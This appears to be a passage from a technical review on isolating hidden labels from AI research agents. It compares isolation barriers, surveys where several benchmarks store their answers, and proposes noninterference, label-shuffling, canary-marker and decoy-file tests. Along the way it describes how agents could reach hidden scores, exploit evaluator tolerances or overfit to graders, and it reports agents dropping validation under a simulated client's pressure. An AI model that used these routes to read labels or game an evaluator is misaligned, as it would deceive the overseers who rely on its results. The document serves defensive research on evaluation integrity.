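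The only complete remedy is to use outcomes that did not exist when the model was trained. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) makes this point about financial forecasts and adds that the period since a popular model's training cutoff is usually too short to give much statistical power. Unpublished data, such as the scores in the wristband study, should be nearly as safe. Older public data do not always inflate results, though. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, agents did not consistently do better on findings from before their models' cutoffs, although the comparison was coarse.

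### What a disguise costs

Replacing variable names with codes also removes legitimate knowledge, which an agent without labels depends on more than most agents do. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, had five language models predict numerical outcomes on 20 scientific datasets, with and without the real variable names. The names raised the median R² by 0.343 when the models saw five labelled examples, but by only 0.04 when they saw 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit, so the models were using the information each name gives about its values. Memory of the datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because six of them came out after all five models' training cutoffs and the names helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset.

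Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, tested a situation closer to label isolation. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, chose features from their names and a summary of each column, without seeing any rows or outcomes. On three regression datasets, R² was 0.196 higher when the model saw real names than when it saw codes. On three classification datasets, AUROC was only 0.016 higher. With 250 labelled rows available, the loss from using codes is small in classification too. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) found that coded names raised the average error on eight datasets by 1.1 percentage points, though the error fell on two of them.

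Names can also mislead a model. In the blinding study that used boiling points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with measured lipophilicity fell from about 0.72 to 0.35 under the full disguise. But on a dataset of molecular energies, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from about 0.06 to 0.44. Busch and colleagues suggest that the model had wrong expectations about these energies and that the disguise stopped it from using them.

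Replacing column names with codes can also make leaks harder for an agent to spot, as LeakBench's results with renamed columns suggested, so a system that does this needs a separate provenance check.

Cuccarese considers blinding counterproductive for generating hypotheses but useful for ranking items on supplied data. A system like CoDaS does both, so it could blind only the ranking. The agents that read the literature would propose features by name, and the agents that decide which candidates to pursue would see only a code, such as "feature 17", and the feature's statistics. The deciding agents could then no longer favour a candidate because it is famous, but their list would still reflect whatever the proposing agents remembered.

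## Checking that the separation holds

Coded names and statistical corrections do little good if the agent can open the label file. Whether it can depends on how the file is isolated, and "isolation" can mean anything from an instruction in a prompt to a separate computer.

### What each barrier guarantees

In the wristband study, the 100 depression scores are in one file. The table lists five ways to keep the agent from accessing that file, roughly from weakest to strongest. None of them limits the statistics that the runner is designed to return.

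| Barrier | What keeps the agent from reading the file | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | The agent's compliance | The agent forgets or misreads the rule, or never receives it |
| A separate process under the same user account | Nothing | Any code the agent writes can open the file |
| A separate process under another account | The operating system's file permissions | A readable copy exists elsewhere, or the runner executes the agent's code |
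| A container without network access | The file is absent from the container | Somebody adds the wrong folder, or the agent can control the container software |
| A service on another machine | The agent's machine cannot reach the disk | The service's replies reveal too much |

JFC, the particle-physics system, apparently relied on an instruction. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports two results that suggest how instructions fail. In this benchmark, language models build working agents for businesses. In the standard set-up, one agent plans the work and sends written instructions to a coding agent. In 29 of 292 builds, the planner had the name of an input field but never passed it on, so the finished program could not read the documents attached to a request. A planner could also fail to pass on a rule against opening a certain file. In another test, a simulated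 client pressed the agents to cut corners. The agents mostly resisted open pushback but gave way in every measured case where the client wanted to drop validation.

A separate process has its own memory, so scores that the runner loads do not appear in the agent's Python session. But a process that the agent's program starts normally runs under the same user account, and file permissions apply to accounts, so any script the agent writes can open the score file if the runner can. CoDaS's code isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether its isolated subprocesses use a different account or isolate only memory.

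If the runner and the agent use different accounts, the operating system blocks the agent from opening the score file. This protection can fail if the agent has permission to edit the runner's program or if the runner executes code that the agent wrote. The second problem is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent submits each new feature as a Python function and the runner calls it after loading the scores. The function then runs with the runner's permissions and could return the scores themselves as a "feature". It is safer to run the function under the agent's account and let the runner read only the resulting column of numbers.

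A container gives a program its own file system, so the score file is missing unless someone mounts it (makes its host folder visible inside the container). The main exception is Docker's control socket, because a program with access to it can start new containers and mount almost any host folder in them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore leave those operations to an orchestrator outside the agent's container. Cutting off the network also keeps the agent from downloading a public copy of the data, though an agent usually still needs to connect to its language model.

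Keeping the labels on another machine puts them out of the agent's reach even if the container software has a flaw. Only requests and replies pass between the two machines. However, an error message that quotes a volunteer's score reveals that score whether it comes from another machine or from another process on the same machine.

### Where five systems keep the answers

Several recent systems put the answers outside the agent's workspace. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work on problems with a measurable score, such as packing circles into a square. *ScienceFlow* (Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, 2026) presents a system for longer research projects. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 75 clinical tasks. The table compares these three with AppSci-Bench and *ScienceClaw*.

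| System | Where the answers are | What the agent learns from them | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurekAgent | Behind a grading service, outside the workspace | The official score of each submission | Submissions, full transcripts and web searches |
| *ScienceFlow*, scientific-modelling tasks | Outside the workspace, with the evaluator's caches | One score per batch, for 8 to 20 batches | Queries used and the best valid submission |
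| *ScienceClaw* | Inside the evaluator | Feedback on the tasks it learns from | The steps of each execution, with diagnostics |
| HealthAgentBench | In a verification step after the agent has finished | Nothing during the task | Transcripts |
| AppSci-Bench | In an evaluation phase after the agent has submitted | Nothing during the build | Build traces and evaluation reports |

HealthAgentBench has the simplest protection, because the answers are absent while the agent works. In one task, the agent corrects errors in a chest X-ray report. A set-up program with hospital-data credentials downloads the records, puts the correct report where only the verifier will find it, copies the patient's images and earlier reports into the agent's folder, and shuts down. The agent then starts, with no credentials and no internet access except to its language model. A system like CoDaS can't use this arrangement,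 because its agents need results during the search. HealthAgentBench also hides only the test answers. In its cancer-survival tasks, the agent receives a labeled training table, so the barrier protects the final score but doesn't prevent target-informed choices.

Before accepting a task, Liu and colleagues also run several agents on it and check the transcripts, with help from a language model, for unintended shortcuts, such as an evaluation script in the agent's container. If they find one, they send the task back for redesign. This review can find only the shortcuts that those agents used.

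EurekAgent hides its evaluator from the agent and blocks the agent from editing the official result files. Its agents can search the web, so they might find a published solution, but a reviewer can check the record of their searches. Before the search for solutions begins, a preparation agent tests that the grading service works. Xin and colleagues report no similar test that the agent is blocked from the evaluator and the result files. Such a test would be easy to add. At the start of every run, a short script under the agent's account could try to open the evaluator's folder and to open the result files for writing, and stop the run if any attempt succeeded.

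Hiding the evaluator does not limit what an agent learns from its scores. On machine-learning competitions, EurekAgent may run up to 12 rounds with three parallel sessions each, and every session can submit repeatedly. If the grading service uses the same test cases that decide the medals, some of the system's six medals in seven competitions may reflect overfitting to those cases. A hidden evaluator can also have loose tolerances that an agent could find. EurekAgent packed 26 circles with radii that add up to 2.635999, beating the previous AI record of 2.635986. The evaluator lets circles overlap by up to a millionth, so every radius can grow by half a millionth without penalty. Across 26 circles this adds 0.000013, the same as the margin over the previous record. That record used the same tolerance, so EurekAgent may have gained no advantage from it.

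*ScienceFlow* limits the replies much more. In one task, the agent ranks fluorescent proteins by brightness, and 10,343 measurements are hidden. It may submit 20 batches of 128 proteins, and the evaluator returns one number per batch. Returning a score for every protein would reveal up to 2,560 measurements, about a quarter of the hidden set. An agent could still compare two batches that differ in a single protein, but 20 queries allow only 19 such comparisons. The two workers on a task share the query limit, so parallel copies don't each get their own.

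Copies of hidden labels can also appear in the visible data. The older version of the protein dataset had 56,086 rows but only 51,715 different proteins, because several DNA sequences can code for the same protein. The unmodified protein alone appeared 534 times. The team split the data by protein because, with a split by row, the agent could have found many "hidden" proteins in its own table under another DNA sequence. In separate runs on Kaggle competitions, the system could download public pretrained models, one of which might have been trained on the competition's data. For the scientific tasks, which ran with the network off, the team claims only to control leaks during the run, not that the models had never seen the data.

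*ScienceClaw* resets the environment and replays the agent's workflow before accepting its result. This check is useful for catching a workflow that relied on scores left in a Python session, which would fail or give a different answer when replayed. It would miss a workflow that relied on a label file if the file is still readable after the reset, because the replay would give the same answer.

In AppSci-Bench, the separation depends partly on a language model, which plays a client the agent has to interview. This simulated client has access to the success criteria and should reveal details only when asked, so an agent that asks clever questions might learn more than the designers intended. The containers also can't protect answers that are already public. Of the 50 held-out questions about customer records, 30 come from an earlier benchmark that publishes its answers.

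### Checking the inputs without running the agent

Some leaks can be found by reading the code that builds the agent's prompts. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2026) use this check in *Evidence-Driven LLM Agent for C-to-Synthesizable-C Conversion and Verification*, which describes a system that rewrites ordinary C programs so that hardware-design tools can accept them. The system's four agents must not see the reference solution, the stored test answers, repairs made by people or the outputs of competing systems. A program builds every prompt from a schema, a fixed list of named fields, and no schema has a field for any of these items. Anyone with the code can confirm this without running an agent. Zhao and colleagues call the result an auditable observation about their implementation, not a theorem.

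The caution is justified because a schema restricts field names but not what a text field contains. One permitted field holds up to 80 lines of raw error output. In this system the risk is small, since the test compares the new program with the original C program, which the agent already has. But in the wristband study, 80 lines of error output could contain dozens of depression scores without any field called "score".

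Stored advice creates a similar gap. The system can retrieve "repair cards" from its earlier runs, each showing code before and after a successful fix. With the cards, 87.9% of the programs passed every stage, compared with 78.5% without them. A card from an earlier run on the same program would give the agent a working fix, and the prompt would still match its schema. People check each card line by line for reference solutions and test labels before adding it to the collection, so this part of the separation depends on their judgement.

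A label-isolating runner can avoid free text by choosing its replies from a fixed list. For example, if it may return only the direction of a correlation and one of four ranges for the p-value, there are eight possible replies. As long as a separate program rejects anything outside the list, no error or bug in the statistical code can cause another reply to reach the agent. The fixed list also makes it possible to count the possible transcripts, about 10^90 for a hundred requests, which the bounds on overfitting require.

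### A noninterference test

Reading code cannot rule out every leak, because information can pass through files, logs and software that nobody thought to inspect. A noninterference test checks for such leaks by changing only the hidden labels. The version proposed below combines this test with recording and replay, and does not come from any of the systems above.

1. Run the pipeline once and save everything the agent receives, every response from its language model, and every statistic from the runner.
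2. Replace the label file with one that has the same name and format but different scores.
3. Run the pipeline again with the same random seeds. Use the saved responses in place of the live language model.
4. Let the runner calculate with the new labels, but replace the permitted numbers in its replies with the saved ones. Leave the rest of each reply alone.
5. Compare everything the agent would have seen in the two runs, including prompts, tool outputs, error messages, file listings and the list of available features.

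Saving the model's responses is necessary because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even with fixed settings. The saved responses remain valid as long as the agent's inputs match, and the first mismatch shows where the leak is. Step 4 matters because different labels produce different correlations, which would otherwise change everything that follows. AgentScore's privacy audit also compared paired runs, but it tested how much the permitted results reveal about one patient. Here the permitted results stay the same, so any difference must have reached the agent by another route.

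Clock times and process numbers differ between any two runs. To find these harmless differences, the tester can first run the pipeline twice with the original labels, then ignore only the fields that differ. The tester can also add a deliberate leak, such as a log line that prints one score, to confirm that the comparison detects it.

The replacement labels determine which leaks the test can find. Shuffling the 100 scores among the volunteers leaves their average unchanged, so a log that contains the average would look identical in both runs. A second replacement file should therefore contain new values. A third should contain a malformed entry, to check whether the runner's error message includes it.

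The developers also have to decide which outputs to permit, and a permitted output can itself reveal something about the labels. The features that CoDaS's overlap analysis removes might depend on the labels, so agents that can see which features it removed could learn something about the outcome. This is not necessarily a flaw, but a description of what the agents can learn should include it.

Suppose a leak makes an agent choose a certain feature in 60% of runs instead of 50%. Without replay, the test would need about 385 live runs with each set of labels to detect this with 80% probability. At the published cost of a CoDaS run on the depression data, the 770 runs would take about $3,000 in model fees and nearly nine months on one machine. A replayed run needs no new model responses, so it adds almost nothing to the fees.

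A clean result covers only the events of that run. If the agent never tried to open the score file, the test doesn't show what would have happened if it had, so the script that tries the forbidden routes is still necessary. The test also misses proxies, because the second depression questionnaire stays in the feature table whichever labels the runner holds. It also can't detect outcomes that the language model remembers from training.

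### Running the pipeline on shuffled labels

Some leaks come from how a pipeline uses labels it is allowed to read. A common example is a feature that averages the outcome over a group. Suppose the wristband volunteers come from several clinics, and an agent with access to the scores gives each volunteer the average score at their clinic. Because that average includes the volunteer's own score, the feature will correlate with the outcome even if the clinics do not differ at all. The correlation is about one divided by the square root of the group size, which is 0.71 with two volunteers per clinic and 0.32 with ten. Both values fall below a 0.85 overlap threshold, so that check would miss the leak.

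A developer could forbid such averages in the prompt, but this would have the same weaknesses as any other instruction. The developer has more control if only the runner holds the labels, because the agent then has to request the average. The runner can reject the request, or it can calculate the average within each set of training groups, so that no volunteer's score is used to predict itself.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents a software package that checks biomedical models for leakage. In its worked example, 40 simulated people have three measurements each, and the features are unrelated to the outcome. A model scored an AUROC of 0.54 on these features and 0.92 when it also received each person's average outcome. Cross-validation kept all of a person's rows in the same fold, but this didn't prevent the leak because the averages were calculated from all the rows beforehand.

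Shuffling the labels can expose this kind of leak. The tester shuffles the scores among the volunteers before any program reads them, then reruns everything, including the steps that build features. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the features and the scores, so the final model should do no better than chance on held-out cases. If it does better, label information has reached it improperly. The test needs held-out cases because an agent that searches 200 noise features will find some that appear to predict the scores in its own data, even without a leak.

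Simulations by Korkmaz indicate which leaks such a test would catch. In one part, the outcome was pure noise, as it is after shuffling. Korkmaz then added several kinds of leaking features. The table shows how often a model's predictions matched the outcome significantly better (at the 0.05 level) than they matched shuffled versions of it.

| Leaking feature | Share of datasets with a significant result |
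|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| A noisy copy of the outcome | 100% |
| The average outcome for a person or laboratory batch | 92–99% |
| A later value of a biomarker | About the same as with no leak |

The test's false alarm rate was somewhat higher than the expected 5% because it kept the model's predictions fixed and shuffled only the labels they were compared with. Korkmaz recommends retraining the model on every shuffle, which is slower but should bring the rate down to 5%.

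The last row shows the main kind of leak that shuffling misses. A later biomarker value predicts the outcome only through a real relationship, and shuffling destroys that relationship along with the leak. The same is true of length of stay in the hospital data and the second depression questionnaire. A pipeline full of such proxies would pass the shuffling test, so it still needs a check like LeakBench's provenance verifier.

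In a weaker use of shuffling, which is easy to confuse with this one, an analyst leaves the pipeline unchanged and checks only whether it scores higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Korkmaz warns that this comparison can't distinguish leakage from genuine signal, since both raise the score on the real labels. CoDaS's permutation check has this limitation, so it could not catch a disguised copy of the outcome.

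### Markers in the label file

The tester can also look for leaks by searching the transcripts for the hidden answers. This works poorly for depression scores, because whole numbers from 0 to 24 appear in almost any log. To make the scores recognisable, the tester can add random decimals, storing 14 as 14.381905527746, for example, and have the runner drop them before it calculates anything. If that long number turns up in something the agent received, a score has leaked, and the decimals show whose it was. To detect leaks of whole rows, the tester can add an invented volunteer with an unmistakable name, as long as the runner leaves that row out of its statistics.

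The search has to cover everything the agent received, not only what it wrote, because an agent can read a score without mentioning it. Markers reveal only direct copies. They disappear if a program rounds the scores, averages them or stores them in a compressed file. A search for markers also cannot detect that a feature was removed from a list because it correlates with the outcome, but the noninterference test would.

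A decoy file can also test whether the agent goes looking for the labels. The tester puts a file of invented scores where the agent can read it, tells the agent not to open it, and logs every access. If the agent opens the decoy, an instruction alone would not have protected the real file. If the agent does not open it, it may have followed the instruction, or never listed that folder and so never seen the file.
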